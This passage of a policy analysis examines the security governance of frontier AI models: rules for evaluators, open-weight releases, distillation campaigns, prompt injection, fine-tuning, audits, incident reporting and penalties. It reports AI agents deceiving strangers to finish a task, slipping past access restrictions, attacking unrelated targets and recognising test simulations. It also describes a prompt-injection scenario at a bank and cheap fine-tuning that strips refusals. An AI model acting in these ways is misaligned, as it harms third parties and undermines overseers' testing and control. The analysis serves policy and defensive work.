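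AISI published its account within a week of discovering the incident, after contacting GitHub, which hosted the project. But voluntary reporting can be much slower. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June, and that the authorities were not notified until September. The owners of an affected system need to know quickly so they can look for damage while the evidence is fresh. A duty to tell them shouldn't depend on whether the incident caused deaths or large financial losses.

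### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluators

Two parts of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* govern evaluators. Appendix 3.4 covers the people who test a model, whether they work for the developer or outside it. They should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Testing for biological dangers, for example, requires both experience in testing models and knowledge of biology. The Code suggests qualifications such as a relevant doctorate, three years of applied experience, or having designed a recognised test.

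The same appendix requires developers to give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's internal signals, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It gives 20 business days as an indication of adequate time for most tests. That is about four weeks, close to the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows the US government.

Under Appendix 3.4, developers are to consider the security risks that such access creates for the model and take "appropriate" measures, but the appendix doesn't specify any. A developer could require evaluators to work on locked-down machines in its offices, or could just send them a password.

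Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Evaluators must have "appropriate" internal and external information-security protocols and must agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission, which helps keep the test questions secret.

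These provisions protect the developer's secrets and the integrity of the test, but they include little to protect everyone else. AISI's July set-up would arguably have satisfied them, since it had expert staff, a model with its filters off, security monitoring good enough to catch the problem, and a sandbox, as the Code prescribes.

The Code binds only the developer. If an evaluator leaves a connection open by mistake, the AI Office can ask whether the developer chose a qualified evaluator, but it can't fine the evaluator under the Code.

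### Advice on building a test environment

The most specific official advice came out on 12 November 2026. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), on the Australian government's cybersecurity site, is written for organisations that test how well AI models can hack, including with safeguards reduced or disabled. It advises them to:

- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
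- give it as few permissions as possible, and passwords or keys that expire quickly;
- rehearse an emergency shutdown;
- use what they learn from incidents to improve later tests.

The guidance, which is voluntary, also advises against relying only on instructions or the model's built-in safeguards, and AISI's replays appear to support that advice. A rehearsal might have exposed the fault in the automatic stop that failed at OpenAI in September.

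UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, but that it hopes shared best practice will later inform formal standards. Sharing practice before setting standards is sensible if the methods are still changing, as they were at both AISI and OpenAI that autumn. It also means a careless evaluator may face no minimum standard for several years.

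OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. If high-risk tests required a similar document, evaluators would have to explain, before starting, why the model needed the internet and what would stop it from misusing the connection.

### Models in government hands

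Governments face the same problems when they test models, and the public knows even less about how governments handle these problems. Executive Order 14409 promises protections to developers, but the details are still unpublished. Outsiders can't tell whether the weights stay with the developer or go to a government facility, who may use a version of the model without safeguards, or when officials must delete a copy.

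If the weights stay on the developer's servers during testing, there is no extra copy to steal, but the developer might be able to see the classified questions that officials enter. Copying the weights to a classified network protects the questions, and that network may well be more secure than the developer's own. But the second copy gives foreign spies another target, and the developer has to rely on security it can't inspect. A public standard could set minimum protections for both arrangements without revealing test questions or building layouts.

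These risks grow when several governments test the same model. If the United States, Britain and the EU each test it separately, the developer has to trust three sets of staff and computers. Joint tests would reduce the duplication. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to share access to models, and later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June 2026, and an international network of institutes discusses testing methods.

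There is still little public guidance on whether one government may pass a model or its test results to another, or on who must warn the developer if something leaks. Political decisions can also cut off testers' access to a model. On its face, the US export-control letter of June 2026 barred even British government testers from using Mythos 5 without a licence.

### Who can demand a model

The government evaluators differ more in legal power than in what they want to test.

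| Evaluator | Can it compel access to a general-purpose model? | Basis for access |
|---|---|---|
| United States: the Commerce Department's testing centre and the NSA | No | Voluntary agreements and the framework under Executive Order 14409 |
| Britain: AISI | No | Developers' cooperation |
| Germany: national authorities | Not under the AI Act's rules for such models | Developers' cooperation, or work on the Commission's behalf |
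| EU: the Commission, with an evaluation capacity planned for 2027 | Yes, the Commission can | Article 92 of the AI Act, backed by fines |

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when other information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface, source code or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so German authorities could not use those rules to demand access to a model themselves. The planned evaluation capacity would give the Commission more staff and equipment to use this existing power.

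The American centre, which AISI now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, can't require a developer to submit a model. However, American developers do face the threat of export controls.

Developers are under no comparable pressure to cooperate with AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that its access to unreleased models has been under threat. Relying on goodwill has some advantages, since developers trusted AISI enough to let it switch off their filters and might share less with a regulator that could fine them. But a developer can also stop cooperating when it expects bad results, which is when a test would be most useful.

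### Is outside testing worth the risk?

Every outside evaluator adds people, accounts and computers through which a model could leak or do harm. The 2026 record supports this concern, since Anthropic's four cases, Meta's case and the July attack all happened in environments that outsiders had built. A company that tested only in-house would also have to enforce fewer confidentiality agreements and share fewer secrets.

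But OpenAI's September incident happened inside the company, so in-house work does not guarantee containment. Developers also have a commercial interest in favourable results and may miss dangers that a fresh team would notice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Government evaluators can add knowledge of national security threats that companies lack. Despite its faults, the July test showed that a model customers were already using would deceive strangers to finish a task when its filters were off. The follow-up work found similar problems in other companies' models.

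The harder choice is between making a test realistic and keeping it contained. AISI's later evaluation used 100 simulated scenarios, so no real person was at risk. In September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked unrelated targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, so a sealed test can still find dangerous behaviour. But Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the July attack because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. As models get better at spotting tests, evaluators will have more reason to want real connections.

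Lawmakers could keep connected tests legal but require anyone who tests a frontier model with its safeguards off to monitor the run live, rehearse the shutdown, keep the network closed unless there is a written reason to open it, and notify outsiders affected by an incident within a few days. The same duties should apply to companies, contractors and government institutes, because all three had incidents in 2026. Small non-profit evaluators might struggle to pay for a secure test environment. Developers or governments could lend them one, provided the host can't read the test questions.

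## What do the rules leave uncovered once a model is in use?

Once a model is in use, several organisations control different parts of it. The developer trained the weights, a cloud company may run the computers, one business builds an application on the model, and another uses the application to serve its customers. In the EU, each of them has some security duties, but these come from separate laws that leave some tasks unassigned. The California, New York and Illinois laws place duties only on the developer.

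The division of responsibility also depends on how the developer supplies the model. A developer that hosts its own model keeps the weights, runs the filters and decides when to update, while its customers control what the model can read and do. If the developer publishes the weights, whoever downloads them becomes responsible for all of this.

### A bank and a downloaded model

Suppose a German bank builds and uses an assistant that answers questions about payments. The bank downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on old conversations with customers, runs it on rented servers and lets it look up accounts. The assistant is not used to decide who gets a loan, so it is not a high-risk system under the AI Act.

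The bank's security duties here come mostly from two general laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to keep personal data secure. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU financial companies since January 2025, requires the bank to manage the risks of all its technology.

| Task | Who has the duty | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the rented servers | The cloud host and the bank | Little, for ordinary threats |
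| Protect the customer records | The bank, and the host when it processes them for the bank | Little, for ordinary threats |
| Check the downloaded model for backdoors | The bank, as part of managing technology risk | A required test, and a reliable one to require |
| Keep the model's refusals working after fine-tuning | Nobody specifically | Any rule on the subject |
| Stop hidden instructions from misusing the assistant | The bank, in general terms | A required level of resistance |
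| Warn the bank of a flaw found after the download | Nobody clearly | A list of who has the model |
| Delete old versions of the fine-tuned model | The bank, if they contain personal data | A rule about weights as such |

DORA holds the bank responsible even for work it outsources, and requires it to write security terms into its contracts with technology suppliers. That works for the cloud host but probably not for the model's developer, because a free download comes with a licence and no continuing service, so the bank has nobody to call when something goes wrong.

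A bank that rents a hosted model can negotiate with its supplier. eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* (2026) suggests that contracts with suppliers may need to define more clearly who discloses vulnerabilities, who patches them and who is responsible for changes to the model.

### Open-weight models

The EU Code's duty to protect weights ends when the developer publishes them, and the developer also loses control over how the model is used. Anyone who downloads the weights, like someone who steals them, can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the refusals from a commercial OpenAI model by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

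This matters more as open models improve. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. It was the first Chinese model to pass Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a leading programming ranking, according to Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on the American debate about such models.

The case for controlling the release of model weights is that publication is irreversible. A company can quickly fix a model it hosts or ban an abusive customer, but it can do neither once the weights are on thousands of private machines. Anthropic says that models trained on its models' answers tend to reach the public without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls because its closed models compete with open ones, but that does not make the argument wrong.

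Part of the case against controls is the harm they could do to businesses that rely on Chinese models. Huxiu describes two open letters from July 2026 opposing a US ban on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed one, which had 133 signatories within days. OpenAI eventually signed it, but Anthropic did not. In the other, 179 start-ups warned that a ban would put many of them out of business, since nearly half of those surveyed had built products directly on Chinese models. These companies have obvious interests too, but the dependence on Chinese models looks real.

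*Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out that a ban would also leave the models available everywhere else, and that defenders use open models. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, in its response. For the bank in the example, an open model has a security advantage because customer records never have to go to an AI company.

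I see no answer to the first of these objections when it is applied to a ban on use. It is a weaker objection to a duty to test a model before publication, the last point at which a regulator can change the outcome. The EU already requires a risk assessment at that point for models with systemic risk, whether open or closed.

### What export controls can reach

Export controls depend on someone controlling what crosses a border, and nobody controls a model's weights once they are published. The Biden administration recognised this and left open-weight models out of its short-lived AI Diffusion Rule, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* confirms. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that such exemptions made the rule largely symbolic, since any developer could escape it by publishing its model's weights.

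*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious one. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export office, issued an interim rule on 15 November to stop companies from getting around the limits on advanced chips by renting the chips remotely in third countries. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would delay the next open model but would not affect those already released.

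China could restrict its own developers, but its new export controls seem unlikely to do much here. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already cleared the controls for overseas use by late October, according to state media reports cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

The Trump administration has favoured open models from the start. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the government opposed export controls on them (Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025)). The secret framework under Executive Order 14409 does not cover open models that have been released. It was never likely to be useful against Chinese open models, because it relies on developers who want the government's goodwill.

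Axios lists other measures that officials have considered for Chinese models, including a trade blacklist and an official warning against using them. Another was a draft executive order from 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. If such a rule applied to the bank's cloud host, it would fill several rows of the table. But no host can honestly guarantee that a model contains no backdoor, so the rule might amount to a ban.

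Any American licensing scheme for model weights would also raise the constitutional question of whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into a licensing regime either way.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is often legitimate. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes an attack when a competitor does it secretly, against the developer's terms.

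The best-documented campaign of 2026 is the one that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) counts more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July. At its peak the campaign ran to nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That works out at about

3,000,000 / 3,500 ≈ 860

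exchanges per account per day, or one every 100 seconds. A busy software agent could easily generate as much, so a simple cap on each account would have caught honest customers too. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

Alibaba mainly wanted Claude's written reasoning, which is more useful for training than the answers alone, and used it for three versions of its Qwen model. Anthropic names seven Chinese companies in all and gives totals for five.

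| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

For comparison, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, reported 16 million exchanges by three companies through about 24,000 accounts.

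These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions, and the companies it accuses are its competitors. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents gives some outside support for the general picture. It found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Such documents can show that the practice is common, but they can't confirm the figure for Alibaba.

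Some of the people harmed had never dealt with Anthropic. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. The requests contained working passwords for several large Chinese companies. A business that rents a hosted model has to trust its supplier about which model is processing its data, and I know of no AI security rule that requires the supplier to prove it.

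The American state laws and the detailed measures in the EU Code protect the weights themselves, so they don't cover distillation. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) says American hacking and trade secret laws are probably not enough against state-linked campaigns on this scale either.

Governments have so far done more to describe the extraction of AI models than to prevent it. On 22 April 2026 a House committee voted 43 to 0 for a bill to identify and sanction foreign companies that extract American models (IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*). The next day the White House issued a memorandum promising to share information with developers, help them work out best practice and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies to account (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, points out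 that exploring measures is not the same as taking them. In June the administration reportedly dropped a plan to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. By mid-October it had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

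Uren doubts that much short of a total ban would stop distillation. Closing one company's accounts leaves intact the grey market where distillers buy access to models. That market also serves Chinese students, professors and programmers, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. Its resellers log their customers' conversations and sell the logs as training data.

Technical defences may be doing better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of harvested data by around 90% to 99%. Even a 90% cut would have left Alibaba with 15 million exchanges, about as many as all three companies collected in the February case. Distillers can also switch to other models. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable 5's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because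 its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. One careful developer therefore can't solve the problem alone, which is the best argument for a common minimum standard. A bipartisan bill to let developers share information about such attacks (Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*) would be a more modest start.

A legal standard would need to define the offence carefully. The Center for Data Innovation objects that the House bill relies on violations of a company's terms of service, which would let each developer decide what counts as an attack. The Nvidia letter also opposed treating lawful distillation as theft.

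### Prompt injection

A fraudster writes to the bank's customer service and hides an instruction in the message telling the assistant to include another customer's recent payments in its reply. The assistant has permission to read both accounts, so the model may follow the instruction without anyone having broken into a system.

Published tests suggest that these attacks succeed less often than they used to, but still sometimes work. In August 2025 Anthropic tried 123 attacks on a version of Claude that operates a web browser. 23.6% succeeded without special defences and 11.2% with them. That November it reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model against an attacker that adapted its methods, and warned that this was still a meaningful risk. The two tests differed, so the actual fall may be somewhat smaller than the difference between these figures.

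In a public competition in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. For most kinds of forbidden behaviour, nearly every agent broke its rules within 10 to 100 attempts. All these results predate the models now in use. But a fraudster can send the bank 100 messages for free, so a low success rate per attempt offers little protection on its own.

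No AI law or official standard covered here sets a minimum level of resistance to manipulated inputs. Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to resist them, but it gives no figure, and the bank's assistant isn't high-risk. China's standard directs providers to watch for injection attacks. It also sets pass marks for a chatbot's refusals, so a numerical rule for resistance is at least conceivable.

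I doubt that a pass mark would help much. Developers would train against the official test, attackers would switch to methods it doesn't cover, and the same 1% matters more for an assistant that moves money than for one that reads opening hours aloud. A rule about permissions would stay useful for longer. The bank could let the assistant open only the logged-in customer's account, and enforce that limit with ordinary software the model can't override. A fraudster's message might still fool the model, but the model couldn't open anyone else's account. Singapore's draft advice on agents leans toward this approach, but it is voluntary.

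### Updates and fine-tuning

A business usually tests a model before adopting it, but updates then change the model. Batzolis and colleagues treat updates as a separate stage of the lifecycle because updates often spread automatically without review and can carry malicious material through a channel that customers already trust. By contrast, a business's copy of an open-weight model changes only if the business changes it, so a flaw that the developer fixed in the next version stays in the old one.

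The bank's own fine-tuning can also undo the developer's safety work. Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless data could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, though the effect was smaller than with harmful examples. The bank would have no reason to expect this and might never test for it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a business that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties, for its modification, roughly when it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Suppose the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, so that the line is at 10^25. The bank trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of old conversations. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that takes

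6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19

operations. The bank could do nearly 170,000 times as much before it crossed the line.

The guideline reasonably spares small firms from duties meant for frontier developers, but it is a poor measure of security because fine-tuning on ten examples can be enough to remove a safeguard. A lighter duty would suit the bank better, such as repeating the important safety and security tests after any fine-tuning and keeping the results.

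The AI Act comes closer to this for high-risk systems. If the bank later used its assistant to decide who gets a loan, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to meet Article 15 from December 2027. Any substantial modification after that would require a new assessment, unless the bank had planned and assessed the change in advance.

### Retirement

A developer that withdraws a hosted model still has the weights. The EU Code requires signatories to protect them until deletion, and on a natural reading the American state laws still cover them as "unreleased". None of these rules sets a deadline for deletion.

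Developers have reasons to keep old models. Researchers may want to compare them with new ones, and investigators may need the exact version that caused an incident. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It must therefore guard a growing archive, including older models that few people use and even fewer are likely to check.

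Deletion is also difficult because copies end up in backups, on test machines and with cloud hosts. If the developer has encrypted every copy, it can make them all useless at once by destroying the keys. This fails for any copy saved without encryption, so it depends on a register of copies, which the EU Code requires but the state laws do not.

The bank's old versions may repeat parts of the customer conversations they were fine-tuned on, so deleting the conversations does not necessarily delete the data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators may order the deletion of a model trained unlawfully. The GDPR therefore gives the bank a reason to delete old versions. It would give no such reason if a model had learned only from trade secrets,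 although the ETSI standard recommends secure disposal in both cases.

Nobody can retire a published model. The developer can stop supporting it and take down the official page, while the copies go on working.

### What sector regulators add

Some of the missing duties come from regulators that don't focus on AI models but supervise the companies that use them. On 7 July 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the heads of the large banks it supervises directly. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, told each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October with concrete measures, funding, named responsibilities and deadlines.

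The letter is about criminals who use AI to find and exploit software flaws faster than banks can fix them. It asks for quicker patching, better monitoring and a check on suppliers, all under DORA's existing requirements. The letter doesn't mention prompt injection, poisoned training data or the theft of model weights. It refers to banks' own use of AI only in passing, for example where Buch says their risk limits should reflect "the internal use of such models".

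Even so, a bank that followed the letter would protect its assistant better. An inventory of third-party software and open-source components should include the downloaded model. Least privilege, which Buch lists among the basic controls, would stop the assistant from reading every account. She also reminds banks that they remain "fully accountable" for the risks of outsourced technology. ECB supervisors are to discuss each plan with the bank, monitor progress and compare the plans across the sector. The ECB postponed its yearly technology questionnaire from September to February to give banks time.

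A bank supervisor has much less power over a bank's suppliers than over the bank itself. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned on the same day that the response has to include AI providers, software makers and open-source maintainers as well as banks (MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*). The EU's three financial supervisors, the European Supervisory Authorities, followed with *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), which suggests measures that financial companies could take under existing law. DORA does let these authorities oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the biggest cloud hosts but no specialist AI developer.

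The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with models more directly. Since 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to plan how they will find and fix security flaws. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA applied this to devices that contain AI. It said manufacturers should consider threats such as data poisoning, model theft, manipulated inputs and leaks of training data, and asked them for evidence of their protections when they apply to sell a device.

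The FDA also addresses updates by letting a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in lung scans and wants to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. Its plan would describe the new data, the tests and the accuracy that the retrained model has to reach. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, but changes outside the plan may need a new application.

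This suits a manufacturer that trains its own model. A manufacturer that builds on a hosted general-purpose model can keep to such a plan only if the model's developer lets it stay on a fixed version and gives it enough warning before switching that version off.

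## Who checks that a developer's security works, and what happens if it does not?

Developers mostly check their own security. Regulators in the EU and the three American states read what developers write about it, but normally nobody outside the company has to test whether a thief could get in.

| Check | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework (three states) | What the developer promises | Developers may redact it, and before 2028 no outsider has to verify it |
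| Model Report (EU Code) | How the protections are meant to stop the chosen attackers | The developer writes it |
| Outside security review (EU Code) | Whether the protections work | Required only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate |
| Annual audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Whether the developer keeps its promises | The promises may be weak |
| Incident report (EU Code and three states) | That a protection has failed | It comes after the failure |
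| Whistleblowing (EU and two states) | What the company has not disclosed | Someone has to risk a career |

Published frameworks reach many readers but contain few details, and the EU's more detailed Model Report goes only to the AI Office. According to the European Commission, signatories of the Code must attach to the Model Report any reports they have from outside evaluators. Those evaluators examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, but not whether an intruder could copy the weights.

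In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission says it expects a company that has not signed the Code to explain how it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

### The Illinois audit

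From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date will have 90 days to comply.

The Act does not create a licence for auditors. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, an auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The text does not mention security expertise, so a firm that is skilled at testing models but has nobody who understands data centres might qualify. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The Act does not expressly forbid individual auditors from having conflicts of interest, but the audit report must disclose them.

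Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including the unredacted framework. The developer may make them read the documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. These limits are understandable, since an auditor's notes on a company's defences would be worth stealing, but they also make it harder to check the auditor's work later. The Act does not expressly give auditors the right to examine the developer's computers or to test their security by attacking them.

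The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The Act does exempt unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain some of them anyway.

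Whether the audit tests security depends on what the developer has promised in its framework. Suppose the developer promises a quarterly review of who can reach the weights. The auditor can find four reviews in the records and report compliance, even if 2,000 people still have access after the last one. If the developer had promised that no more than 40 people would have access, the auditor would have to count them. A promise to withstand attacks by organised criminals would be hard to confirm without a simulated break-in, which the Act does not require.

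The assessment of internal controls could go further, but the Act does not define "internal controls", and its only example is appointing senior staff to implement the rules. The audit also covers only the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency, so an auditor need not check whether the developer reported incidents or protected whistleblowers.

Auditing whether a company keeps its promises still has some value. California and New York rely on their attorneys general to discover that a company has broken its framework, and an attorney general cannot easily see what happens inside a data centre. If an auditor reports a missing control, the state has something to act on, provided that finding is not redacted.

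The late start gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests developers consider a trial audit first. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public reports might not appear until 2029.

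### Must a developer report stolen weights?

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, basic rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
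| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
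| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

The EU rows come from Kodama and Chen's summary of the Code. After the first report, signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must explain the root cause and what the company has done about it.

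The three states do not require developers to report every theft of weights. All three statutes count unauthorised access to weights, or the alteration or removal of weights, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The separate clause on deception might cover a model that deceived its developer in order to copy itself out, but it would not cover theft by a person.

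The whistleblower chapter in AGORA's copy of SB 53 contains a second, wider definition, which also counts thefts that cause property damage. This definition does not change what developers must report.

The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 listed theft, unauthorised access and the "escape" of model weights among reportable incidents, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same narrow definition of a reportable incident as California's law.

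Suppose a developer that has signed the EU Code discovers on 1 March 2027 that an employee has copied an unreleased model for a foreign buyer. It must tell the AI Office by 6 March but does not have to tell California, New York or Illinois. In June, criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The developer must then report to all three states, but only once it learns that its model was involved, which the criminals have good reason to hide.

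The narrow reporting trigger spares officials from reports of minor incidents, such as an employee opening the wrong folder. A rule that required reports only when someone copied a model's complete weights would do that too, and would alert the authorities while they might still catch the thief. Other developers could also check whether the same intruder had accessed their systems. I can find no good reason for a state to require a detailed plan against theft but not a report when the plan fails.

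The public will learn little from the reports because all three states exempt them from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals. Publication starts in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Employees who come forward

An employee may know that a developer never installed a promised control, which an outsider could not learn from reading the developer's framework. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. In Illinois, they may also report to the state's emergency management agency. Large developers must also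 run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

California's law has more force in court. Once an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees in California have a general right to report violations of the law. DLA Piper notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

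In the EU, anyone can contact the AI Office through its online whistleblower tool. Employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation since August 2026, according to Kodama and Chen. Signatories of the Code also promise not to retaliate against anyone who obtains information on systemic risks through work for the company and gives it to the authorities. That wording seems to include contractors, whereas the American protections refer to employees.

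A vague framework weakens this check as well. An engineer who finds that the company ignored a specific promise can report a violation of the law. If the framework contains no specific promises, the engineer has to argue that poor security amounts to a catastrophic danger, which is much harder to judge with one employee's view of the company.

The protection also depends on whom an employee tells. If a developer dismisses a safety researcher in California for telling an outside evaluator that a promised control is missing, SB 53 might not help, because it does not list private evaluators among the people whom employees may safely tell.

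Outsiders would struggle to tell which account was right. Colleagues might keep quiet either way, and regulators that depend on staff to come forward would then hear less.

### Fines and other powers

The European Commission can demand information and access to a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to require a developer to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

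The maximum state penalties are far smaller.

| Law | First violation | Later violations | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million each | Attorney general |
| New York (from 2027) | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million each | Attorney general |
| Illinois (from 2027) | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million each | Attorney general |

For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum is

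3% × $10 billion = $300 million

or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The statutes do not explain how to count violations, so a state might argue that each unprotected server was a separate one. Even so, a lawsuit and the publicity would probably worry such a company more than the penalty.

All three penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but these clauses set no penalty for failing to do so. The clauses also don't let a state order a developer to repair its security or withdraw a model.

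The Commission's power to require changes may matter more for security than its power to fine, because an order to fix a weak defence could prevent a theft. Recalling a model after a theft cannot retrieve the stolen copy. But the Commission has to know that a defence is weak before it can order a fix, and most of what it knows comes from the developer.

### What RAND learned from other industries

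Other industries have faced the same problem. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines what it describes as seven American security regimes, although its overview lists eight. They cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, other defence contracts, cloud services for government, health records and payment cards. The study also draws on published work and on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, held between January and March 2025.

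They concluded that a regime needs four things, and that gaps in security are more common where one of them is weak:

- a leading body with enough authority, money and expertise;
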